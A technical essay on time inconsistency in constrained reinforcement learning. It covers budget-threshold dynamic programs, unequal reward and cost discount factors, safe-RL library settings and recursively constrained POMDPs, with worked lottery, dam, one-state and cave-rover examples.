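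This is a small knapsack problem, in which one chooses which indivisible items to pack under a weight limit. If the agent can randomize, the items become divisible. In the best plan, the winner then saves for certain and the loser squanders with probability 0.115/0.18 ≈ 0.64. This plan reaches the limit exactly and earns 12 + 5.75 = 17.75.

The probability of winning multiplies both the winner's extra satisfaction and extra risk from squandering, so it cancels out of their ratio. A rarer win leaves that ratio unchanged and only makes the item small enough to fit into the budget that the larger item leaves unused. If randomizing is allowed, the winner saves for certain at every ε below 2/7, including all the small values at which the winner squanders under the deterministic plan.

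The objection of Chong and colleagues still holds in a weaker form. If squandering gave the loser less than about 4.2 extra units of satisfaction, instead of 10, the winner's spending would yield more satisfaction for the risk it adds, and the best plan would again ruin every winner. A limit on average risk lets the plan put risk wherever it yields the most reward. It doesn't protect any particular state, and even the worst conduct in a rare state adds little to the total.

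A designer may still have good reasons to rule out randomizing. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial-Time* (2024) describes deterministic policies as predictable, easy to implement and effective for coordinating several agents. In the lottery example, ruling out randomizing lowers satisfaction by 3.75 units and leads to a plan with a strange exception for winners.

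### A dynamic program that hands out thresholds

The remedy is to include the remaining cost budget in the agent's state. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2013) develops a dynamic program that does this for a family of risk measures that includes the ordinary expectation. Its states are pairs (s, b), where s is the usual state and b is an upper limit on the expected cost the agent may still incur from s onward.

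1. For every state and time, find the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from there. An ordinary dynamic program does this. A threshold below that figure leaves no permitted policy.
2. At the last decision, find the best permitted action for every state and every threshold.
3. Work backward. At each earlier pair (s, b), choose an action a together with a threshold b′(s′) for each state s′ that may follow. The cost of the action plus the average of the new thresholds must not exceed b.
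4. To carry out the plan, begin with the original limit, take the chosen action, see which state follows, and continue with the threshold chosen for that state.

For an agent that maximizes reward under a limit on expected cost, without discounting, the third step solves

V(s, b) = max over a and b′ of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b′(s′)) }

subject to c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b′(s′) ≤ b,

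where the sums run over the possible next states and the two V's belong to successive times. With discounting, future values and new thresholds would both carry the factor γ, and the new thresholds could average (b − c)/γ. Unlike a carried-over budget, they may differ from one next state to another.

Chow and Pavone's proof has two parts. First, if each next state's threshold equals the expected cost that an optimal plan from (s, b) incurs from that state, the thresholds satisfy the condition, so the recursion does at least as well as the plan. Second, any action and thresholds that the recursion allows, followed by an optimal plan for each next state, form a policy that stays within b, so the recursion cannot do better than the best permitted plan.

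The resulting policy depends on history because the agent can reach the same state with different thresholds. But the threshold is all the agent needs to know about the past. If it solves the problem again from its current state and threshold, the plan it was already following is still optimal.

This convenience makes updates harder to compute, because each one must choose a number for every possible next state as well as an action. Chow and Pavone note that the resulting optimization can be large and is generally not convex, so a search may find only a locally best solution. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* finds that updates with artificial budgets are as hard as the knapsack problem, so the knapsack in the lottery example is typical. The paper computes these updates approximately by rounding the budgets. If the agent may randomize and the limit applies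 only to the expectation, linear programming solves the original problem in polynomial time.

### The threshold as a martingale

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* adds a formula for the thresholds. Let π be an optimal plan, and let C(π, s) be its expected cost from state s onward. When the agent moves from s to s′, its threshold changes from b to

b′ = b + C(π, s′) − C(π, s).

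At each step, the threshold rises or falls by the same amount as the plan's expected cost. The gap between them stays constant, so a plan that was permitted at the start remains permitted.

The threshold plus all the cost already incurred is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. The threshold alone is not a martingale, because it falls on average by the cost of each action. In the lottery, no cost has been incurred when the result becomes known, so the two thresholds must average 0.3.

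The formula can label an optimal plan with thresholds that keep the plan consistent, but it requires the plan as input and does not help to find it.

### Checking the published solution

Chow and Pavone test their method on the lottery example. They attribute it to Haviv, but it comes from Chong and colleagues, who introduced it as a contrast to Haviv's example. Chow and Pavone's solution saves in both states. They treat satisfaction as a negative cost to be minimized and give this plan a value of −12, with thresholds of 0.165 after a win and 0.315 after a loss.

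Their own equations lead to a different answer. The arithmetic below is not in the paper. At the second step, the best values for each threshold are these:

- A winner gets −50 with a threshold of at least 1, and −30 with a threshold from 0.05 up to 1.
- A loser gets −20 with a threshold of at least 0.4, and −10 with a threshold from 0.2 up to 0.4.

Before the draw, the agent chooses both thresholds, subject to

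0.1 × (winner's threshold) + 0.9 × (loser's threshold) ≤ 0.3.

Thresholds of 1 and 0.2 meet this condition, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. They let the winner squander and the loser save, for a value of

0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × (−10) = −14.

This is better than −12. A threshold of 0.4 for the loser would already use 0.36, so no permitted choice does better than −14. The chosen plan has an expected cost of 0.28 from the start, 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. The update formula therefore gives

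after a win: 0.3 + 1 − 0.28 = 1.02

after a loss: 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.28 = 0.22.

Their average is 0.1 × 1.02 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.3, as it should be.

The printed solution also conflicts with the rest of the paper. Just before it, Chow and Pavone say that the best plan from the start squanders after a win, and one of their theorems is that the program with thresholds has the same value as the original problem. The mistake is easy to miss because the printed thresholds pass the test for later states. They average 0.3, and at 0.165 and 0.315 saving is the best permitted action in both states. A plan can therefore look consistent after the draw and still not be the best plan before it. The mistake affects the worked example but not the theorem or the dynamic program.

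The plan's allocated budgets are 1 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser, which leaves 0.02 of the limit unused. The update formula adds that 0.02 to both branches, giving 1.02 and 0.22. The formula of Chong and colleagues assigns all of it to the winner. Because only one player in ten wins, this raises the winner's budget by 0.2, to 1.2. The winner is permitted to squander under all three budgets (1, 1.02 and 1.2).

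### Consistency through the permission itself

With a threshold of 1.02, a winner who solves the problem again finds that squandering is permitted and best, as the original plan prescribed, so the problem is now time-consistent. But this threshold restores consistency by explicitly granting the permission to squander that Chong and colleagues found objectionable. An agent that keeps its allocated budget carries out the solution to the original problem, even if that solution ruins every winner.

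A designer who wants to protect winners has to change the problem, for example by forbidding any threshold above 0.3 after the draw. With this rule added, the dynamic program's policy saves in both states and has a value of −12. Chow and Pavone printed this solution, which is correct for a problem with a separate limit in each state.

Such a cap would not work everywhere, because some unlikely states need a large budget. Chow and Pavone (2013) give the example of a machine that either runs normally or has failed. Maintenance makes the machine more likely to be running at the next step. Suppose a failed machine costs 0.8, the chance of failure is 0.1 with maintenance and 0.5 without, and the limit on expected cost is 0.2. The agent must do the maintenance, which lowers the expected cost to 0.08. If the machine still fails, the threshold for that state must be at least 0.8, four times the original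 limit. No action there can avoid the cost, so a cap of 0.2 would leave no permitted plan.

The winner and the failed machine both have a large threshold in a state with a one-in-ten chance of occurring. The winner could have kept the risk at 0.05 but uses the large threshold to choose ruin, while the operator of the failed machine has no choice. A threshold is the expected cost the plan allows in a state, whether or not that cost is avoidable. The first step of the dynamic program finds the lowest achievable cost for each state, so a designer could limit the avoidable part, which is the excess over that minimum, instead of the threshold itself. In the lottery, the excess would be 0.95 for a winner who squanders money and 0.2 for a loser who does.

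### What the state has to contain

An agent that has just won should save if its threshold is 0.3 and squander if it is 1.02, so the state "win" alone does not determine what to do. The state must include more information, and two papers that share some authors differ on what to add.

Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, observe that consistency depends on the information used to make decisions. A rule that chooses actions from the current state remains consistent when a disturbance moves the system somewhere unexpected, while a fixed list of future actions goes out of date. Adding a constraint on the probability of some final outcome makes such a rule inconsistent, because the constraint involves the probabilities of all the states the system might be in, which can't be determined from the current state alone. They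 therefore use the whole probability distribution as the state. This distribution evolves predictably once the rule for choosing actions is fixed, so dynamic programming applies.

In the lottery, the distribution after the draw is "0.1 win, 0.9 lose". A planner that uses this distribution as its state chooses for winners and losers together and never treats the result as known. This removes the inconsistency, but a distribution over many states has many dimensions, and one over a continuous range of states has infinitely many. The strategies must also be recomputed if the limit changes.

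In 2022 Carpentier and colleagues replaced the distribution with a much smaller addition, the current level of the constraint. They require the expected value of a quantity g, which depends on the final state, to be at most b. The level Z starts at b. At each step the agent chooses how Z will change for every possible outcome of the next disturbance, and these changes must average zero. At the end, g must not exceed Z on any run.

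They prove that this problem and the original one have the same solutions for the ordinary actions. Given a solution of the original problem, Z can follow the changes in the expected value of g as information arrives, and it then ends at or above g on every run. Conversely, Z's changes average zero, so its final value averages b, and if g never exceeds that final value, the average of g is at most b. They also prove that dynamic programming solves the new problem if the disturbances are independent over time and take finitely many values.

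The limit on the average has become a sample-path constraint with a random level. In the lottery, Z moves from 0.3 to 1.02 or 0.22, and the agent's cost, 1 or 0.2 respectively, stays below Z. This relates to Haviv's point in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that sample-path constraints avoid the conflict with Bellman's principle. It also matches Chow and Pavone's threshold. If g is the total cost over the run, Z is the threshold plus the cost already incurred, which is the martingale described above.

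The theorems show that the usual state and the constraint level together are sufficient. Carpentier and colleagues add that the level "seems to be the minimal information" needed, but they do not prove this. The extended state has one more number for each constraint, so it stays finite, but the agent must now choose how the level changes as well as its ordinary actions.

Their numerical test models a dam that sells electricity over twelve periods. The water level starts at 10 and must be at least 10 at the end with probability 0.9. One method applies a fixed penalty for missing the target and finds the multiplier that meets the limit, about 62.4. The other includes the constraint level in the state. When run from the start, both meet the target in about 90% of 10,000 simulations, with nearly the same revenue.

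Both policies then start in period 3 with a water level of only 5, and the required probability is again 0.9. The policy with the fixed multiplier reaches the target in 83.3% of runs and earns 92.0, while the policy with the extended state reaches it in 90.2% and earns 87.7. The paper concludes that the policy with the fixed multiplier is not time-consistent.

That conclusion depends on the paper's strong definition, which requires a policy to be optimal for every water level and every constraint level. The original constraint applied to the average over all the water levels the dam might have in period 3, so a low level may fall short if higher ones make up for it. The 83.3% therefore does not mean that the fixed multiplier violates that constraint. An older result by Everett, which the paper extends, implies that the policy with the fixed multiplier is still the best one for the probability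 it achieves. It fails when someone imposes a new requirement of 0.9 at a water level of 5. The extended policy can meet that requirement because it takes the required probability as an input.

The dam example also shows the effect of a large budget for an unlikely state in a less contrived setting than the lottery. On some simulated runs where the water is low, the optimal policy abandons the target and releases as much water as possible, letting the dam drain toward its minimum, because a small miss counts exactly as much as a large one. On every run that ends below the target, the probability still required must have dropped to zero by the last period. A policy that tracks the constraint level acts consistently on this permission to miss the target, so a manager who does not want an empty dam after a dry year would need to add a limit on how low the water may fall.

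## One state and two discount factors: costs brought forward or put off

In the examples so far, several possible random outcomes shared one budget, and the conflict arose when the agent learned which outcome had occurred. Re-planning can also go wrong without uncertainty, because an agent with a discounted budget can shift costs earlier or later. Whether it gains by doing so depends on whether it discounts reward and cost at the same rate. Whether the best plan has to change with time also largely depends on this.

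### When a stationary policy is enough

When reward and cost share a single discount factor, the best plan in a constrained MDP need not depend on time or history, even if it is time-inconsistent. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* that if any policy meets the limits from the given start, then some stationary randomized policy is optimal. Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs has the result for finite models. With M constraints, the policy needs at most M more actions than a stationary policy that never randomizes. With one cost budget, the agent therefore has to randomize in at most one state, between two actions.

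*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* goes through the proof. For a given policy and start, define the occupancy measure

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps t,

which is the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The expected discounted reward is the sum of ν(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the same holds for cost. Two policies with the same ν therefore have the same reward and the same cost.

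For any policy, we can build a stationary one that chooses action a in state s with probability ν(s, a)/ν(s), where ν(s) is the sum of ν(s, a) over the actions. Discounted visits to a state come either from the start or from a transition one step earlier. This balance determines every ν(s) once the action probabilities are known. Both policies satisfy the same balance, so they have the same ν, and the stationary policy is just as good.

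The stationary policy depends on the start because ν does. The blog post shows this with two states, left and right, and a discount factor of zero, so that only the first step counts. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but adds −1 to a second total. On the right, it always earns a reward of 1 and adds 1 to the second total. The second total must be at least zero on average. An agent that certainly starts on the left must stay there. If it starts on the left with probability 0.75, it can move with probability 1/3. If it starts there with probability 0.5 or less, it can always move.

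Re-planning can also be unsafe when the optimal policy is stationary. In the discounted version of Haviv's example, the committed plan is stationary because it takes b with probability 2/9 whenever the agent is in y, but the re-planner still abandons it.

### One choice, repeated forever

The following example does not come from any of the papers discussed here. There is one state. At every step the agent can "take", which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or "wait", which brings neither. The cost discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 1. If the agent takes at step t with probability pₜ, and β is the reward discount factor, its problem is:

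maximize Σ βᵗ · pₜ, subject to Σ 0.9ᵗ · pₜ ≤ 1.

Taking at step t earns (β/0.9)ᵗ units of reward per unit of discounted cost. The agent should use its budget at the steps where this ratio is highest.

| Reward discount | Committed plan | Its reward | Reward of best stationary policy | Fresh-budget re-planner | Its reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Takes once, at step 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Takes at every step | 5 | 10 |
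| 0.9 | Any plan that uses the whole budget | 1 | 1 | Depends on how it breaks ties | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 0.95 | Waits, then always takes from step 22 | 6.5 | 2.0 | Waits forever | 0 | 0 |

With a reward discount of 0.8, the ratio falls by about 11% per step, so the agent should spend the whole budget at once. It takes at step 0 and never again. A re-planner with a fresh budget faces the same problem at step 1, so it takes again, and it does the same at every later step. Its discounted cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the general ceiling d/(1 − γ) for fresh-budget re-planning. Every plan it makes is within the budget and has it stop taking after the current step.

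With a reward discount of 0.95, the ratio of discounted reward to discounted cost rises by about 5.6% per step, so the agent should put costs off. Taking at every step from n onward has a discounted cost of 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below the budget of 1 at n = 22, where it is 0.985. The remaining 0.015 allows the agent to take at step 21 with probability 0.14. This plan earns about 6.5, while a stationary policy can take with probability at most 0.1 and earns 2.0.

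A fresh-budget re-planner follows this plan at step 0 by waiting. At step 1 it solves the same problem and finds that it should start taking at step 23 instead of 22. Each new plan delays the start by another step, so the re-planner never takes, uses none of its budget and earns nothing.

When both discount factors are 0.9, every plan's reward equals its discounted cost, so all plans that use the whole budget tie. If the solver returns a plan that takes now with probability q, the re-planner takes with probability q at every step, at a discounted cost of 10q. This cost is 10 if the solver returns a plan that takes immediately, 1 if it returns the stationary policy, and 0 if it returns a plan that puts off taking. Changing the solver could therefore turn an agent that stays within its budget into one that incurs ten times the cost, with no change to the model. A small change to the reward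 discount factor has the same effect, since the re-planner always takes at 0.899 and never takes at 0.901.

An agent that foresees its re-planning does better on cost. Suppose it expects to take with probability p at every later step. Those steps have a discounted cost of 0.9 × 10p = 9p, which leaves 1 − 9p for the present step. The agent uses all of that, so its expectation is correct only if p = 1 − 9p, which gives p = 0.1. Taking with probability 0.1 at every step is the best stationary policy, whatever the reward discount. It uses exactly the full budget, but earns 0.5 instead of 1 in the early-spending case and 2.0 instead of 6.5 in the late-spending case.

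### Carrying the budget forward

The carried-over budget gives the committed plan in both cases where the discount factors differ. With a reward discount of 0.8, the agent spends 1 at step 0 and has (1 − 1)/0.9 = 0 left, so it can never take again.

With a reward discount of 0.95, the agent does not take at first, and its budget grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per step, reaching 1.11 at step 1, 2.87 at step 10 and 9.14 at step 21. Discounted to step 21, taking at every step from 22 onward costs 9. This leaves 0.14, so the agent takes at step 21 with probability 0.14, as in the committed plan. If it does not take, its budget at step 22 is about 10.2. Taking at every step forever costs only 10, so the limit no longer restricts the agent.

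Allocated budgets would lead to the same choices, because there is only one possible next state. The one complication is the lottery at step 21. If the agent subtracts the lottery's expected cost, 0.14, its budget at step 22 is exactly 10 and it follows the committed plan to the end. If it subtracts the actual cost and the lottery selects take, it has only (9.14 − 1)/0.9 ≈ 9.04 left and will probably have to wait at step 22. Subtracting the actual cost keeps the agent within the budget on every run, unlike the committed plan, but lowers its expected reward by about 0.05.

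### Why the best plan has to change with time

The proof that stationary policies suffice works only with a single discount factor. In the plan that takes once at step 0, "take" accounts for 0.1 of the discounted time at a factor of 0.9, but 0.2 at a factor of 0.8. A stationary policy would have to take with probability 0.1 to match the plan's cost and 0.2 to match its reward. For the late-spending plan, the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.33. A stationary policy takes with the same probability at every step, so it cannot match both the cost and the reward of either plan.

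In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, Feinberg and Shwartz proved that in this situation, if any policy meets the limits, there is an optimal policy that becomes stationary and stops randomizing from some step onward. Before that step, its choices may depend on time and may be random, but randomization adds no more actions in total than there are constraints. The late-spending plan has this form, with one constraint, one lottery at step 21 and a fixed action from step 22. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for minimizing one discounted cost under a limit on another with a different discount factor.

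Policies of this kind also exist when the discount factors are equal, as an alternative to the stationary optimum. The stationary policy in the example tosses a coin at every step, but taking once at step 0 and then waiting earns the same reward without a coin. When the factors are unequal, time dependence can be necessary even without a constraint. *Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (1994) showed that when the objective is a sum of discounted rewards with different factors, there may be no stationary policy within a given margin of the optimum, even with finitely many states and actions.

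*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) reviews why, in finite models, an optimal policy must eventually choose only actions that are optimal for the criterion whose discount factor is closest to 1. Any other action loses at least a fixed amount under that criterion, while the amount the other criteria can still contribute shrinks in comparison over time.

In the example, a multiplier λ turns the problem into maximizing Σ (βᵗ − λ · 0.9ᵗ) · pₜ. With a reward discount of β = 0.95, the reward's weight shrinks more slowly than the cost's, so the agent eventually always takes. With β = 0.8, the cost's weight shrinks more slowly, and the agent eventually always waits. In the late-spending case, λ = (0.95/0.9)²¹ ≈ 3.11. For this λ, Carmon's general formula guarantees that the agent takes at every step from step 64 onward, but it already does so from step 22.

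With unequal discount factors, an agent that carries forward a multiplier instead of a budget must also keep track of the time. With equal factors, an agent that keeps its multiplier has no reason to change its plan. With unequal factors, the multiplier in the units of step t is λ · (0.9/β)ᵗ. In the late-spending case, it falls from 3.11 at the start to 1 at step 21, where taking becomes worthwhile. An agent that still applies 3.11 at every step never takes. In the early-spending case, any λ between 0.89 and 1 supports the plan. If λ is 0.95, for example, the multiplier should rise to 1.07 at step 1, and an agent that leaves it at 0.95 takes at every step. Carmon describes the general construction, which adds the time to the state and rescales the rewards to match. The result is an ordinary discounted MDP in which Bellman's principle holds.

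Other ways of weighing the future can require policies that change with time. Carmon and Shwartz, in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, identify a class of discount functions for which optimal policies become stationary from some step onward, and report that outside this class they generally do not. According to *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, when the limit is on an average over an infinite run, the optimal policy is randomized and non-stationary in the general multichain case.

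### If the agent may not randomize

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate. Without coin tosses, the one-state example has only two stationary policies: always take, which costs 10 and exceeds the budget, and never take, which earns nothing.

Here, a plan that depends on the time step can match or nearly match the best randomized plan without randomizing. With equal discount factors, taking once at step 0 earns 1, as much as any policy can. So if the agent may not randomize, a non-stationary plan can be better than every stationary one even when reward and cost share a discount factor. With a reward discount of 0.95, the agent can take at step 21, wait at step 22 and always take from step 23. This costs 0.996 and earns 6.49, compared with 6.52 for the best randomized plan.

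The survey illustrates the same point with an example adapted from White (1982). A single state has three actions, which yield 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1 and 1 on two criteria. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the third action gives discounted totals of 10 and 10. Alternating between the first two does better on both criteria, with totals of about 15.8 and 14.2. According to the survey, an agent that can randomize does not need to alternate, because a mixture of stationary policies gives totals at least as good.

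Finding a plan that doesn't randomize is also harder. The blog post shows that even checking whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. The proof starts from the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits each of N points exactly once. Each point becomes a state, each connection becomes an action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting point. A deterministic policy that returns every m steps earns a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints force this total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ), so only a complete round trip satisfies them.

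With many different discount factors, the problem is hard even for agents that may randomize. The post cites a theorem from Feinberg (2000) that checking whether a permitted policy exists is NP-hard with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with its own discount factor.

Dynamic programming also needs care in this setting. White proposed equations that work backward and keep, for each state and time, every combination of totals that no other policy beats on all criteria. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, tested them on a problem with two states and three decisions. The equations' solution includes the totals 30.0 and −7.8, but a search of all 64 deterministic policies based on state and time found none that achieves them. The equations combine the best continuations for different next states. If two routes later lead to the same state, these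 continuations may prescribe different actions there, and an agent can carry out both only if it remembers which route it took. Mifrani proved that the equations are correct when policies may depend on past states. The thresholds in Chow and Pavone's dynamic program serve a similar purpose.

*Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes* also uses dynamic programming to construct optimal policies without randomization for discounted problems. In *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, Dolgov and Durfee (2005) allow several discount factors and restrict the search further, to policies that are deterministic and stationary. This restriction makes the problem computationally feasible with mixed integer programming, an optimization method in which some variables must be whole numbers. But it can also rule out much better policies, as in the one-state example,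 where the only permitted policy left is to wait forever.

### Whether an unspent budget should grow

An agent that follows the late-spending plan incurs no cost for the first 21 steps and the maximum cost at every step after that. The plan correctly solves the problem as stated, but whether a designer would want it depends on what the cost discount represents.

If cost is money, it is reasonable for the unspent budget to grow. A fund of 1 that earns 11.1% interest per step grows to 10.2 after 22 steps. Falling prices have the same effect. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz give the example of computer components, whose prices fall at an exponential rate, and point out that the rates for different parts of a problem are unrelated. A firm that expects equipment prices to fall faster than its revenue loses value has good reason to wait and then buy a lot.

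A cost discount of 0.9 can also represent a system that fails with probability 0.1 after each step. The system has only about a 0.1 probability of reaching step 22, so a budget of 10.2 at that step is a large budget for an unlikely state, like the winner's budget in the lottery example. But a failed system usually stops earning rewards as well as incurring costs, so its reward discount should be no higher than 0.9. This interpretation is therefore a better fit for the agent that spends early than for the one that saves up.

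No such justification exists if the cost is an injury or a pollution spill. Avoiding harm today does not make ten times as much harm acceptable 22 steps later, especially if the later harm would affect different people.

A designer can allow this by accident when converting a limit on frequency into a discounted budget. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) sets the budget d with the rule d ≈ rate/(1 − γ), where γ is the cost discount. If dangerous actions are allowed in 10% of steps and γ is 0.99, the budget is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The rule assumes, as the paper states, that costs occur uniformly over time, but an agent that gains by waiting will not spread them evenly. It could stay within a budget of 10 by avoiding dangerous actions until step 230 and then choosing them at every step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it would take 770 dangerous actions, although the designer meant to allow only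 100.

Discounting can lead an agent to accept a permanent cost even when its only objective is to minimize cost. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) compares a route to a goal, with costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the way and none afterward, with a loop that costs 1 per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the route has a discounted cost of about 11.4 and the loop only 10, so the agent stays in the loop and never reaches the goal. At 0.95, the route costs about 13.1 and the loop 20, so the agent goes to the goal. The paper notes that a careful choice of discount factor could avoid the problem.

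### Limits without discounting, and limits at every step

An undiscounted limit removes the incentive to wait. Suppose the total cost over the whole run must not exceed 1. Taking later incurs the same cost as taking now and earns less, so the agent takes once at step 0, even with a reward discount of 0.95. The remaining budget is d − c, which does not grow. However, any stationary policy that takes with positive probability eventually exceeds the limit, so the agent has to remember whether it has already used up its budget. A re-planner with a fresh budget at every step would take every time, and its total cost would grow without bound.

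A limit on the long-run average cost is a poor substitute when reward is discounted. If the average cost per step must not exceed 0.1, the agent can take at every step as long as it eventually stops, because no finite number of steps affects the average. Stopping later always earns more, so there is no best plan, and an agent that keeps re-planning never has a reason to stop. Feinberg and Shwartz note in the same chapter that mixtures of discounted and average rewards may have no optimal policy.

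A per-step limit prevents the agent from bringing costs forward or putting them off. If the expected cost at each step must be at most 0.1, the agent takes with probability 0.1 at every step, whatever the reward discount, and re-planning doesn't change its policy. The agent gives up as much reward as one that foresees its own re-planning. With more than one state, the limit would have to apply separately in each state the agent can be in, or the conflict in Haviv's example could return.

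A less strict option is to require that the expected discounted cost from every step onward, not only from step 0, is at most 1. Let Cₜ be the plan's remaining discounted cost at step t. Then pₜ = Cₜ − 0.9 · Cₜ₊₁, and with a reward discount of 0.95 the total reward becomes

C₀ + 0.05 · (C₁ + 0.95 · C₂ + 0.95² · C₃ + …).

Every Cₜ should therefore equal 1, its maximum. The agent again takes with probability 0.1 at every step, so it can no longer save up its budget. With a reward discount of 0.8, the agent would still take once at step 0 and then stop, which the rule permits. If it re-plans, it takes at every step, because each new plan satisfies the rule even though the sequence of first actions does not. The rule is therefore enough for an agent that commits to its plan, but an agent that re-plans also needs a record of the costs it has already incurred.

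### Discount factors in current software

Current libraries for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error under constraints, differ in whether they separate the two discount factors. OmniSafe has one setting for the reward discount, "gamma", and another for the cost discount, "cost_gamma". Each can have any value from 0 to 1, so a user can create either of the unequal cases above by changing one number. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for Safe Policy Optimization, another such library, lists a single discount factor of 0.99. It also lists separate "lam" and "lam_c" settings for reward and cost, both 0.95, but these control how the algorithm estimates the benefit of an action and do not change the weight of future costs in the problem itself.

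Even when the reward and cost share a discount factor, the cost limit may be set for an undiscounted sum. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, define the problem with one shared discount factor but observe that many tasks set the limit as an undiscounted sum over an episode. They warn that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost it restricts. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) also mixes the two in its experiments. The algorithms learn from discounted costs, but the evaluation uses undiscounted totals, with a limit of 25 per episode.

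A discounted total can be much smaller than the undiscounted total of the same costs. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an undiscounted total of 25, evenly spread, means a cost of 0.025 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is 2.5, so using 25 as the discounted limit would allow ten times as much cost.

The effect on timing is less clear. An undiscounted limit corresponds to a cost discount of 1, so with a reward discount of 0.99, an agent that solved the problem exactly would bring costs forward. But Lim and Yoo define their problem for stationary policies, which can't wait until step 22 or stop after step 0 unless the state reveals the time. In the method that Safe Policy Optimization documents, the agent also weighs estimated reward against estimated cost, using a multiplier that it adjusts based on the cost of whole episodes. The mismatch between discounts may therefore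 affect the size of the multiplier more than the timing of costs. The risk is greater for an agent that observes the time or replans as it acts.

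## A rover in a cave: re-planning measured in experiments

The comparisons of committed and re-planned policies so far rest on calculation. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compares them in simulation, on problems where the agent cannot see all the relevant information. The re-planner uses a carried-over budget, so it keeps track of its past costs but does not stick to its earlier plans.

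### Two tunnels and a noisy sensor

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives noisy observations and keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. It updates the belief by Bayes's rule after every action and observation. The beliefs then serve as the states of an ordinary MDP, where each action's reward and cost are their expected values under the current belief. A constrained POMDP also limits the expected discounted cost from the initial belief.

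In the example by Ho and colleagues, a rover has to drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. The expected cost must not exceed 5. A sensor reports correctly, with probability 0.8, whether A is rocky. If it reports rocks, the rover's belief that A is rocky rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and the expected cost of driving through A rises to 8. If it reports no rocks, the expected cost falls to 2. The two reports are equally likely.

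The version with full numbers has no discounting. At the start, the rover can choose tunnel B, which earns 10 and always costs 5, or it can approach tunnel A and read the sensor first. Driving through A earns 12 whatever the reading, but the expected cost is 8 in half of all runs and 2 in the other half. Always taking A therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is just within the limit, so this is the best plan from the start. In half of all runs, the rover then drives into A expecting a cost of 8, although it could still turn to B. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

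The plan allocates a budget of 8 to the bad report and 2 to the good one. Approaching the tunnel incurs no cost, so the fresh budget and the carried-over budget are both still 5. If the rover re-plans after a bad report, A is therefore forbidden and it switches to B, but by then the switch no longer earns the reward of 10. Ho and colleagues point out that the rover would have done better to take B at the start than to head for A and re-plan on the way.

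Re-planning also lowered the reward in the lottery example, but there the player had no decision to make before the draw. The rover does make an earlier decision, and bases it on a plan it will abandon half the time. A rover that accounted for its own re-planning would take B immediately.

### A limit at every history

Ho and colleagues propose to change the problem. In a recursively constrained POMDP, the limit applies at every history the policy can produce, where a history is the full record of actions and observations so far. Let W(h) be the discounted sum of the costs that the agent expected, at the time of each action, along history h. If the agent has taken t steps and its belief is b, the rest of the policy must satisfy

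W(h) + γᵗ · C(π, b) ≤ d.

Solving for C(π, b) gives a limit of (d − W(h))/γᵗ, which is the carried-over budget. The agent updates this budget at each step with the rule (d − c)/γ, where c is the action's expected cost under the current belief, not the damage the agent actually suffers.

In the cave, the new limits forbid tunnel A after a bad report. Approaching A can then earn at most 12, and only half the time, so the best policy takes B at the start and earns 10. Its expected cost is 5, the same as the old plan's, but every rover now incurs 5, whereas under the old plan half of them incurred 10 and the others nothing.

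Bellman's principle holds again because the branches no longer share a budget. At any history h, the agent can switch to a better continuation that satisfies the limits from h onward without affecting the limit at any history on another branch. The limits before h still hold, because if every possible next step is within its carried-over budget, the current step is within its budget too. As in an unconstrained MDP, if such a switch would improve a policy, that policy was not optimal. Ho and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an extended state of belief and remaining budget.

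Randomizing becomes unnecessary for a similar reason. Suppose a policy chooses randomly between two actions. The history records which action the agent took, so each action leads to its own set of later histories, with their own limits. If the randomized policy satisfies all of these limits, each action also satisfies them on its own, and the agent can always take the one that earns more. Under a limit on the average cost, the agent may need to randomize because a low-cost action can offset a high-cost one.

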